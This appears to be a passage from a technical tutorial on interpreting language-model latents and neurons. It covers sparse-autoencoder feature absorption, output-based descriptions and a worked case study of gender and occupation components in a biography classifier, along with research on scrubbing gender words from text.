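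$$f_0 + f_1 \;=\; 1 \cdot f_0 + 1 \cdot f_1 \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{f_0 + f_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activations add up to 2 with two latents and to about 1.41 with one, so a penalty on their sum favours the single latent. Using the single latent doesn't cause errors elsewhere, because every instance of "short" starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present.

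Many explicit gender markers fit this pattern. "Actress" implies a woman, so a latent for "actress" could absorb the female direction. A latent that activates on "she", "Mrs" and "daughter" would then fail to activate on "actress", and its top examples would not show this exception. "Nurse" doesn't imply a woman, so a nursing latent that absorbed the female direction would cause errors on texts about male nurses.

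Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly has the largest effect. A gender latent could be checked similarly by running explicit gender markers through the model, each in several sentences, and noting which ones fail to activate it. If a probe still detects gender at those words, the model represents the information but the latent doesn't capture it.

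### Close negatives

Descriptions can also be too broad, and random inactive texts rarely reveal this, as in the earlier detection example. Suppose a latent activates on "she" only in medical texts. The description "the word 'she'" scores 0.99 in detection when two of 100 random inactive texts contain "she", but only 0.50 when all the inactive texts are non-medical and contain "she".

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Most latents activate in less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random inactive text is unlikely to contain the relevant word. They suggest looking for counterexamples among the texts that activate latents with similar directions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead uses inactive sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and these were better at exposing wrong descriptions.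 The paper also divides each description into components, so that it can cover a latent with several meanings, and revises it step by step.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI test used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. The test would therefore miss the error about 95% of the time.

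To find such errors, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description and put them in sentences. They also searched a corpus for texts that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. They tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted 50% of the texts that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. The researchers counted any activation above zero, so many of the texts that didn't fit the descriptions may have activated the neurons only weakly.

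Close negatives are also useful for abstract labels such as "reasoning". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents selected by comparing reasoning with other text. The study inserted individual tokens to see whether they alone could activate the latents, and used a language model to look for counterexamples. Its conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that rewording the most strongly activating reasoning texts could suppress the latents. These latents may therefore respond to wording that often accompanies reasoning, just as a supposed gender latent may respond to the vocabulary of an occupation.

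### Effects on the model's output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict a neuron's effect on the model's output, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model output 2001. They ran similar tests for other concepts, including verbs and locations. They replaced the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest.

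On most tasks, this had about as much effect as replacing the activations of random neurons. Choosing neurons by how selectively they activated on the relevant words worked much better, so the descriptions had missed some influential neurons. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer. Other neurons may also contribute to the answer, as with the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found.

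Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe latents and neurons by the tokens they promote. Their first method, VocabProj, takes a direction $v$ and computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v).$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activation vectors into token scores. A language model then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second method, TokenChange, strengthens the latent while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

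One latent activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Either description alone would be incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test how well descriptions captured a latent's effect on the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated one set of text while strengthening that latent and two more while strengthening other latents. A judge model then chose the set that best matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on top-activating examples, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange.

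Top examples were better for describing what activates a unit. A description passed the test for this if sentences that fitted it activated the unit more strongly than other sentences did. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of descriptions based on top examples passed, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange. Combining the three kinds of evidence generally gave better results on both tests than using any one alone.

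Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% the output description was more general, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate latents that were inactive throughout a corpus. Using prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes and suppresses, the researchers activated 62% of the seemingly inactive latents they tested in the model's main activation vectors, but only 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Many of these successes came from artificial prompts with just a beginning-of-text token and one other token, so they don't show that the latents have a clear meaning in ordinary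 text.

Some latents are easy to describe by their effect on the output but hard to describe by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. They therefore introduced intervention scoring, which measures how much more probable a scorer finds a description after reading text generated with the latent strengthened. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low fuzzing score may mean that a latent is easier to understand through its effects. A latent could also activate on nursing terms and promote "she". An explainer would then describe it as "nursing" from the top examples and "female pronouns" from the promoted tokens, and both descriptions would be correct.

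Switching a latent off is another way to measure its effect, but the results can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked latents by how much their removal damaged the model's predictions. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of the top latents were partial copies of one dominant direction, and their other components cancelled out. Removing one disrupted that cancellation, so the damage didn't show that the latent represented an important concept.

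### Reading neurons from their weights

VocabProj needs no corpus, but if a neuron mixes several concepts, its list of tokens will mix them too. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate these concepts using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, starts with a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ that strongly favours or disfavours a small set of tokens. It minimises

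$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ contains the token scores for $v$. The kurtosis, $\text{Kurt}(z)$, is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and most are close to the average. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times in total. A neuron that responds to both gender and occupation might yield one vector for "she", "her" and "Mrs" and another for "nurse" and "ward".

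Avrahamy and colleagues checked the vectors by removing them from the neuron's input weights one at a time. Each removal cut the neuron's activation to nearly zero on texts that matched the removed vector and hardly changed it on other texts. They then combined the descriptions of each neuron's vectors and compared the results with descriptions optimised on top-activating examples. For passages ranked between 100 and 500 by activation, a judge model chose ROTATE's description as the better explanation in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the 100 strongest passages, ROTATE nearly tied with descriptions that combined top examples and VocabProj.

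This suggests that weights reveal patterns missing from the very top of the list. But passages ranked 100 to 500 still activate the neuron strongly, so the comparison doesn't cover most weak activations. Finding the vectors requires no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues described them using both each vector's tokens and its top-activating examples, so the descriptions can still depend on the corpus.

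### A sampling scheme

A researcher who suspects that a latent represents gender could collect the following texts from each corpus.

| What to collect | Number | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest passages, at most one per document | 20 | Candidate descriptions |
| Random activating passages, ten from each fifth of the activation range | 50 | How many of the activations a description covers |
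| New sentences similar to the strongest passages, including several for each explicit gender marker | 50 | Exceptions, including those due to absorption |
| Inactive passages that share words or topics with the activating ones | 50 | Descriptions that are too broad |
| Continuations of neutral prompts, with and without the latent strengthened | 20 pairs | Effects on the output |

The numbers are only a suggestion, but they are large enough to correct the mistake in the invented example. With ten passages from each fifth, the estimated share containing "she" would usually be within about 11 percentage points of the true 30%, whereas the top 20 passages give 100%.

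The explainer should see only half of each group, along with the tokens that VocabProj finds, so that the other half can be used to test its description. Each group needs its own score, because an average would hide the gap between them. In the invented example, "she" would score 100% on the strongest passages and about 30% on those from across the range.

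## A worked case: gender and occupation in a biography classifier

In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) tried to build a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies without relying on gender. They split the classifier's activation vectors into components, measured how much each component mattered for predicting gender and occupation, and removed those that mattered mainly for gender. They also interpreted some of the components by marking the words that affected each one most. We can therefore check each interpretation against the component's two importance scores.

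### The biographies and the classifier

The biographies come from Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name and a phrase such as "is a registered nurse". They found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. Each biography's occupation label comes from its first sentence, and their classifiers had to predict it from the rest.

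Each biography is labeled male or female based on its pronouns, so "she" and "he" predict the label almost perfectly, and any good gender classifier trained on this dataset will use them if it can. Occupation predicts gender much less well. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that gender can be guessed from occupation alone with 62% accuracy.

RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, reached 86.4% accuracy after being trained to predict the occupations. As in the BERT experiments, the activation vector is the model's final vector for the first token. A much smaller network predicted gender from these vectors with 96% accuracy, although RoBERTa had been trained on the biographies only to predict occupations.

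### Splitting the vectors into 20 components

Jourdan and colleagues stacked the activation vectors into a matrix $A$, with one row per biography, and used SVD to approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx UW, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{20} u_{ij}\, w_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation vector of biography $i$. Each $w_j$, a row of $W$, is a latent direction, and the coefficient $u_{ij}$ measures how much of that direction the biography contains. Because the directions are perpendicular, the coefficient equals the biography's projection score along the direction divided by a constant, so ranking biographies by either one gives the same top-activating examples.

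Perpendicular directions are convenient because removing one leaves the coefficients of the others unchanged, but they don't necessarily separate gender from occupation. In the doctoral thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, which describes the method in more detail, Jourdan (2024) acknowledges that in an unfavourable case every component could contain information about both.

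### Measuring a component's importance

To measure importance, Jourdan and colleagues shrank the coefficients at random and recorded how much a classifier's output changed. They multiplied each of the 20 coefficients by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilt the activation vector from the results and gave it to the classifier. From many such trials they estimated each component's total Sobol index:

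$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}\!\left(Y \mid M_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the classifier's output, $M_i$ is the mask for component $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of all other masks. The numerator is the variance in the output when only $M_i$ changes, averaged over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance when all masks change.

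Suppose there are only two components and the output is $4M_1 + 2M_2$. The variances are proportional to the squares, 16 and 4, so the first component has an importance of 80% and the second 20%, even though the first has only twice the effect. The percentages can also add up to more than 100%, because the index counts an interaction once for every component involved. If the output is $M_1 M_2$, for example, each component has an importance of 4/7, or 57%, and the two add up to 114%.

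The thesis defines the output $Y$ as the gap between the classifier's two highest scores. The gender classifier has only two scores, so the gap measures its confidence, regardless of which gender it favours. Jourdan and colleagues computed the indices once with this classifier and once with the occupation classifier. They numbered the components by the ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, starting with the highest. Component 1 therefore matters most for gender relative to occupation, but it doesn't necessarily account for the most variation in the vectors.

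### Marking words by occlusion

The Sobol index doesn't reveal which words a component responds to. To find them, the researchers used a technique from *COCKATIEL*, an earlier paper by Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023). The technique, called occlusion, masks one word at a time, runs the model again and records the change in the component's coefficient:

$$\phi(k, i, j) = u_{ik} - \tilde{u}_{ik}^{(-j)}$$

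The first term is component $k$'s coefficient for text $i$, and the second is its coefficient after masking word $j$. In an invented example, "She teaches nursing in Leeds" has a coefficient of 0.9. Masking "She" lowers it by 0.6 to 0.3, and masking "nursing" lowers it by 0.1 to 0.8, so a figure would shade "She" much more darkly than "nursing". The method can also mask whole clauses.

Occlusion gives better evidence than a list of top-activating examples because it changes the text instead of only comparing texts. If masking "she" lowers the coefficient, the word contributed to it in that biography, whatever other words usually accompany "she".

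An unmarked word may still matter. If a biography contains "she" four times, masking one occurrence leaves three others, and the coefficient may hardly change. The COCKATIEL figures can also hide a word's effect, because they give each word the colour of the component for which it matters most. If masking "she" changes one component by 0.6 and another by 0.5, the word is coloured only for the first, and the two components look more distinct than they are.

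In COCKATIEL, which used NMF, a drop in a component's coefficient always means that the text contains less of that component. With the switch to SVD, coefficients can also be negative, so "she" and "his" can both have large effects on a component while pushing its coefficient in opposite directions.

### Readings that are clear in RoBERTa and less clear in DistilBERT

Jourdan and colleagues present three components from RoBERTa and three from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. From each model, they chose one that matters mainly for gender, one about equally for gender and occupation, and one mainly for occupation. The ratio in the table is gender importance divided by occupation importance.

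| Model | Component | Gender | Occupation | Ratio | What the marked words and biographies suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 | Pronouns such as "she" and "his" |
| RoBERTa | 8 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | Occupations with a gender imbalance |
| RoBERTa | 19 | 12% | 33% | 0.4 | Professors |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 36.51% | 6.63% | 5.5 | Pronouns, and occupations such as nurse and surgeon |
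| DistilBERT | 10 | 12.42% | 13.57% | 0.9 | Nurse and surgeon, but also professor and physician |
| DistilBERT | 18 | 16.63% | 37.45% | 0.4 | Common occupations, mainly professor and physician |

The description and the scores agree most clearly for RoBERTa's component 1. Its most strongly marked words are explicit gender markers, and by its scores, it matters over six times as much for gender as for occupation.

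Component 8 is harder to interpret. Its biographies are mostly about dietitians (92.8% women in this dataset), models (83%), chiropractors (26.8%) and software engineers (16.2%). Jourdan and colleagues reason that a component that helps to identify these occupations will also help to identify gender. But the four occupations have little in common besides their imbalance, which is visible only in the dataset's statistics, not in the marked words. Two are mostly female and two mostly male, so a component that ordered occupations by gender would place the two pairs at opposite ends. If all four are at the same end, the component may just combine several occupations, which would not be surprising with 28 occupations and only 20 components. To judge whether the imbalance is meaningful, we would also need to know how often four randomly chosen occupations are this unbalanced.

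In DistilBERT the descriptions overlap. Component 1 responds to pronouns but also to nurses and surgeons, who appear again in component 10. The thesis calls these components "more porous" than RoBERTa's. The DistilBERT component with the highest ratio still mixes explicit gender markers with correlated vocabulary, so RoBERTa's component 1 doesn't show that SVD separates the two in general.

### Where the readings and the scores disagree

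RoBERTa's component 19 has a gender importance of 12%, only four percentage points below that of component 8, which Jourdan and colleagues describe as informative about gender. Yet they conclude that component 19 provides little information on gender, because it concerns professors, who make up 29.7% of the people in the dataset and are 45.1% women. If the effects simply add up, as in the first invented case above, an importance of 12% corresponds to an effect about 61% as large as that of component 1, since $\sqrt{12/32} \approx 0.61$.

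In a clearer example, the marked words of DistilBERT's component 18 suggest occupation, but its gender importance is 16.63%, higher than the 12.42% of component 10, which the researchers present as the mixed one. Component 18 comes later in the order only because its occupation importance is higher still, which lowers the ratio. A 2024 revision of *TaCo* describes 16% as moderate for RoBERTa's component 8 but 16.63% as "lower" for component 18. The thesis describes the 16.63% more carefully, as not negligible.

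A component that appears to be about professors could matter for gender in several ways. The marks may have missed the pronouns because pronouns occur repeatedly. Academic vocabulary may also correlate with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues merged professors of all subjects into one occupation, so a component that separates nursing from engineering professors would help to predict gender even if the occupation as a whole were gender-balanced.

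A plot in Jourdan's thesis supports the idea that a model's activation vectors can contain gender information even for a gender-balanced occupation. Jourdan used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, to display DistilBERT's activation vectors. Physicians, whom the thesis describes as gender-balanced, formed two separate clusters, one of men and one of women. Attorneys also split visibly by gender within their cluster. The share of women in an occupation therefore doesn't tell us whether the vectors of its members reveal their gender.

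Alternatively, component 19 may contain no information about gender, and its importance may come from the way the Sobol index works. Suppose a component has a coefficient of 1 in every biography, and the gender classifier adds this number to its score for "woman". Masking the component would change the classifier's confidence, so the component would have a positive importance even though a constant coefficient can't distinguish women from men. This is more likely with SVD than with PCA, because SVD doesn't subtract the average vector first. The index also includes interactions, so component 19 could matter partly by changing how the classifier uses component 1.

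The marked words don't show which of these explanations is right. A more direct check would be to predict gender from component 19's coefficient alone. If the accuracy were no better than always guessing the more common gender, the component would contain no usable gender information by itself, and the description "professors" would fit both the words and the data. If the accuracy were clearly better, the description would be incomplete.

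### Few components and no blind readers

Jourdan and colleagues chose the six components in the table from 38 (20 in RoBERTa and 18 in DistilBERT) because they represented different balances of gender and occupation, so the six don't show how readable a typical component is. For each one, they display several biographies, which show that certain words affect the coefficient in those texts but not how often the same words explain it in the rest of the dataset.

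The researchers also knew the scores when they interpreted the words. Someone who knows that a component has a gender importance of 16% and an occupation importance of 12% will look for something related to both, and "gender-imbalanced professions" is a natural answer. Someone without the scores might have written "health, technology and fashion jobs". The thesis says that a person found the theme of each component by hand, and proposes using a language model to speed this up. A more direct fix would be to have readers describe all 20 components without seeing the scores and then guess which ones matter most for gender. This precaution is necessary because people can find patterns even in random directions, as annotators in the BERT study did for most sets of top sentences.

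The choice of decomposition greatly affects how well people can interpret the components. When Jourdan and colleagues replaced SVD with PCA, the marked words had no clear connection to gender or occupation, although PCA worked about as well for removing gender information. They note that another explanation method might have made sense of the PCA components. PCA's subtraction of the average vector doesn't directly explain the unclear marks, because it shifts the coefficients before and after masking by the same amount. Either the directions themselves or the examples the researchers happened to read must differ. In both cases, failing to recognise gender in a component's words is not evidence that the component lacks gender information.

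According to the thesis, the SVD software produced different components depending on how many were requested. In theory, the first 18 should be the same whether 18 or 20 are requested, apart from their signs. The DistilBERT readings come from the 18-component version, so a researcher who requested 20 might have described other directions.

### Tests of COCKATIEL's explanations

The COCKATIEL paper evaluated its method on beer and film reviews and applied NMF to one class at a time. *TaCo* applied SVD to all occupations together, so good results with COCKATIEL don't guarantee good interpretations in *TaCo*.

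For the beer reviews, Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict whether a reviewer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. People had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews, but the model had no access to these marks. For each aspect, the researchers looked for the component whose marked words best matched those marked by people. They measured the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of the component's marked words that people had also marked) and recall (the share of the words marked by people that the component found). The table compares the results for 20 components with those of ConRAT, a model designed to select the passages that justify its predictions.

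| Aspect | COCKATIEL | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL's advantage comes from recall, which averaged 58.4% against 39.7% for ConRAT. Its precision was slightly lower, at 40.6% against 43.8%, so more than half of the words it marked were outside the passages that people had chosen. The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best component for each aspect using the same 994 reviews on which they reported results. The test shows that some component roughly matches each aspect, but not that a person who reads a given component will describe it correctly.

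The second test checked the importance scores, using film reviews from IMDB. The researchers removed components one at a time and tracked how much the classifier's score for its prediction fell. It fell faster when they removed the components with the highest Sobol indices first than when they removed them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. Adding components back gave the matching result. This is good evidence that the index identifies components the classifier depends on, and a reason to take component 19's 12% seriously. But the result would have been the same even if every component's description had been wrong.

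The researchers chose those descriptions by hand and acknowledge that another reader might choose different ones. They also did not establish whether the explanations help people predict what the classifier will do, a property known as simulatability.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later tested this with language models in place of people, using four datasets that included the ten most common occupations in Bios. The language model received a description of the task and, in some versions, the components' most and least activating words. It then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts without any explanation of those texts. NMF gave the best results overall. SVD did well on several standard measures of how accurately and simply the components represent the vectors, but its components were less useful for predicting the classifier's answers.

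A replication by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, again ranked both SVD and PCA near the bottom. These tests therefore don't reproduce the clear difference in *TaCo* between readable SVD components and unreadable PCA components, though the tests represent components by lists of single words rather than by marked biographies. In one example from Bios, the SVD explanation for the occupation "dentist", in a set with physicians and surgeons, used a component with the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against dentist. The explanation from a sparse autoencoder used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

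Despite this difference, the language model predicted the classifier's answers equally well with either set of explanations, scoring 0.712 on average. Poché and colleagues suspect that it mostly inferred the occupation from the biography itself. On several datasets it scored above 0.7 when given only the class names, even though the classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the correct class would have scored only 0.5.

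Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The explanations that scored best in that version only revealed which class each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier works. Simulatability scores are therefore weak evidence for or against a component's description. A detection test on new biographies would check readings such as "professors" for component 19 more directly.

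## Gender information that remains when explicit gender words are removed

RoBERTa's professor component mattered for predicting gender even though its marked words indicated an occupation. To find out how much gender information a text contains apart from its pronouns and names, researchers scrub it by deleting or replacing explicit gender markers, then train a classifier to predict gender from the rest. These classifiers usually do better than chance, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because definitions of "gender" vary between studies and the lists of words to remove are often incomplete.

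### What "gender" refers to

Suppose a woman writes the German sentence "Er ist Krankenpfleger" ("He is a nurse"). Four properties of this sentence could be called gender.

| Meaning | Value in this sentence |
|---|---|
| Grammatical form of the noun | Masculine |
| Gender of the person described | Male |
| Gender of the writer | Female |
| Stereotype of the occupation | Female |

A latent direction could follow grammatical gender, even in words that have nothing to do with people. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) describe an earlier comparison in which German and Italian nouns for objects had more similar vectors if they shared a grammatical gender. The top-activating examples for a "feminine" direction in a German model might therefore be about doors and lamps, because the German nouns for both are feminine.

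The gender labels in Bios come from pronouns, so they give the gender of the person described. Jourdan and colleagues sometimes call this the gender of the biography's author. The two are often the same, because many people write their own biographies in the third person, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they can't be sure who wrote each one.

A single paper can also use "gender" in two senses. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained one probe to predict the gender of the person a biography describes. They trained another to predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation, taken from US labour statistics, using sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy" with the pronoun masked. The second probe could succeed without any information about a particular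 person.

### Two opposite mistakes

Researchers can mistake vocabulary correlated with gender for a concept of gender. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier that gives someone a lower probability of being a software engineer because their biography mentions softball. A researcher studying that classifier might find a direction that activates on mentions of softball and label it "women", although it might activate just as strongly for men who play softball.

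A text can still carry gender information after its explicit gender words are removed, so it shouldn't be assumed to be neutral. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare removing these words, which they call scrubbing, to orchestra auditions in which candidates play behind a curtain. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender to the jury, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

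Even words that are only slightly more common for one gender can add up. If words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ occur independently of each other within each gender, then

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)}{P(\text{man} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)} = \frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{woman})}{P(w_i \mid \text{man})}.$$

Suppose a biography contains five words that are each 1.5 times as common in biographies of women, and that women and men are equally common overall. If the words are independent evidence, the odds that the subject is a woman are $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ to 1, so a classifier that guesses "woman" will be right 88% of the time. In real texts, some words are more common in biographies of men, and several words may come from the same topic and so add little to each other. Still, a classifier can be fairly accurate without any word that a reader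 would recognise as gendered.

### Scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the first scrubbing experiment on Bios. They deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". To prevent a classifier from inferring gender from occupation, they took 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each of 21 occupations. A classifier that used only which words were present predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

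Part of this success came from gender markers that the list had missed. The network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". All five are explicit gender markers, although they may describe someone other than the subject of the biography, such as a midwife's patients. Extending the list would help, but after plotting every word's correlation with gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all the correlated words wouldn't be feasible.

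De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that removing some markers changes how a model uses the others. A network trained to predict occupations gave more attention to "women" when its training texts had been scrubbed. It also gave considerable attention to "she" in unscrubbed test biographies, although the word never appeared in its training texts. They attribute this to the pretrained word embeddings, which already represented "she" as similar to other words. Attention is only a rough guide to a word's influence, but the result suggests that a model trained on scrubbed text can still respond to the scrubbed words later.

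Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa. Their probe predicted gender from the vectors of a model trained on occupations, and its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 68.8% with scrubbing. To see what gender information was left, they trained a simple word-based classifier on the scrubbed biographies, removed the ten most predictive words for each gender, and repeated the process. The words it found for women included "husband", "women", "nurse", "children" and "families", and those for men included "chief", "companies", "computer" and "sports". The paper lists "husband" among the words that scrubbing removes, so some markers appear to have survived the researchers' own procedure.

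Many of the other words reflect occupations, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the search among nurses only. The words that predicted women included "midwife" and "faculty", and those that predicted men included "emergency", "forces" and "mental". These words suggest different specialties and workplaces within nursing, and similar differences might also explain why the professor component matters for gender.

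### Why 90% accuracy remains in one study

Jourdan and colleagues found that scrubbing had a much smaller effect. They replaced first names with "Sam" and other gender markers with entries from a dictionary, then trained a new RoBERTa classifier to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. It reached 90% accuracy, compared with 99% for a classifier trained on the original biographies.

| Study | Original texts | Scrubbed texts | Accuracy from occupation alone |
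|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | – | 65.5–68.2% | 50% |
| Orgad and colleagues | 90.7% | 68.8% | 50% |
| Jourdan and colleagues | 99% | 90% | 62% |

Part of the difference is due to occupation. The first two studies tested their classifiers on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, while Jourdan and colleagues kept the natural imbalance. This can't explain the whole difference, because occupation alone gives only about 62%.

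Their classifier also had more opportunity to learn weak cues. They trained all of RoBERTa on gender, using about 70% of the roughly 400,000 biographies, while De-Arteaga and colleagues used 42,000. Orgad and colleagues' probe used vectors from a model trained for another task, which may have discarded some gender information. Gender was considerably easier to extract from RoBERTa before that training than after it.

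The remaining 28 percentage points between 62% and 90% probably come from several sources. First names missing from the name list and gender markers missing from the dictionary stay in the text, so the remaining information may not all be implicit. Specialties within an occupation add information, as with the nurses. People may also describe women and men differently, and women and men may choose different things to say about themselves. Jourdan and colleagues report only the two accuracies, so we can't tell how much each source contributes.

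The second classifier had to learn from whatever was left, so its 90% accuracy shows how much gender information the scrubbed texts contain. The nine-point fall doesn't measure how much the first classifier relied on explicit markers. That classifier might have used almost nothing but pronouns, because they were sufficient. The fall also represents a tenfold increase in errors, from one biography in 100 to one in ten.

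A successful probe also does not show that training taught the model about gender. Orgad and colleagues measured how far a probe could compress the gender labels, where a higher score means gender was easier to extract. RoBERTa scored 4.1 after training on the original biographies and 1.7 after training on scrubbed ones, but a RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.6. As Heap and colleagues found with SAEs, a model with random weights can still preserve structure from its input.

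### Gendered clusters without the gender direction

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and remove a gender direction from the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg examined two such methods for word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). The first, from Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 study of occupations, sets the projection on a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. The second, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

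Removing one direction leaves most of the similarity between words intact. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a dot product of 0.62 and coordinates of 0.3 and 0.4 along the gender direction. That direction contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so removing it lowers the dot product to 0.50. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

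To measure this, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that projected furthest towards each gender in the ordinary embeddings and used an algorithm to divide them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they compared each occupation's original gender projection with the number of male-associated words among its nearest neighbours.

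| Test | First method, before | After | GN-GloVe, ordinary version | Gender-neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on other words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between projection and neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

"Gender" here means a word's original association, which is closest to the stereotype meaning above. The results show that gender-associated words still form groups, but not that the model has a second concept of gender. In the first method's vocabulary, the words with the strongest projections included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite" at the female end, and "rookie", "burly" and "training camp" at the male end. Grouping words by topic might separate many of these just as well. The female words also included "mums", an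 explicit gender word that should have been excluded.

For building a fair CV classifier, it makes little difference whether the clusters represent gender or topics that correlate with it, because the classifier could disadvantage women in either case. This risk is Gonen and Goldberg's main concern. The difference is essential when labelling a direction, however, and labelling the remaining clusters "gender" could be the first of the two mistakes.

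Names may also contribute more to the clusters than pronouns do. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, merged pairs such as "he" and "she" into single tokens throughout a corpus before training embeddings on it. They conclude that stereotypical names, not gendered words themselves, are the main source of gender bias in such embeddings.

Names further complicate the interpretation because they indicate more than gender. Romanov and colleagues grouped the embeddings of names from Bios into 12 clusters. Two contained mostly female names, and the names in both were also mostly white. Another contained mainly Asian names. A direction that activates most strongly on female names could therefore partly reflect race or nationality.

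### Recommendation letters

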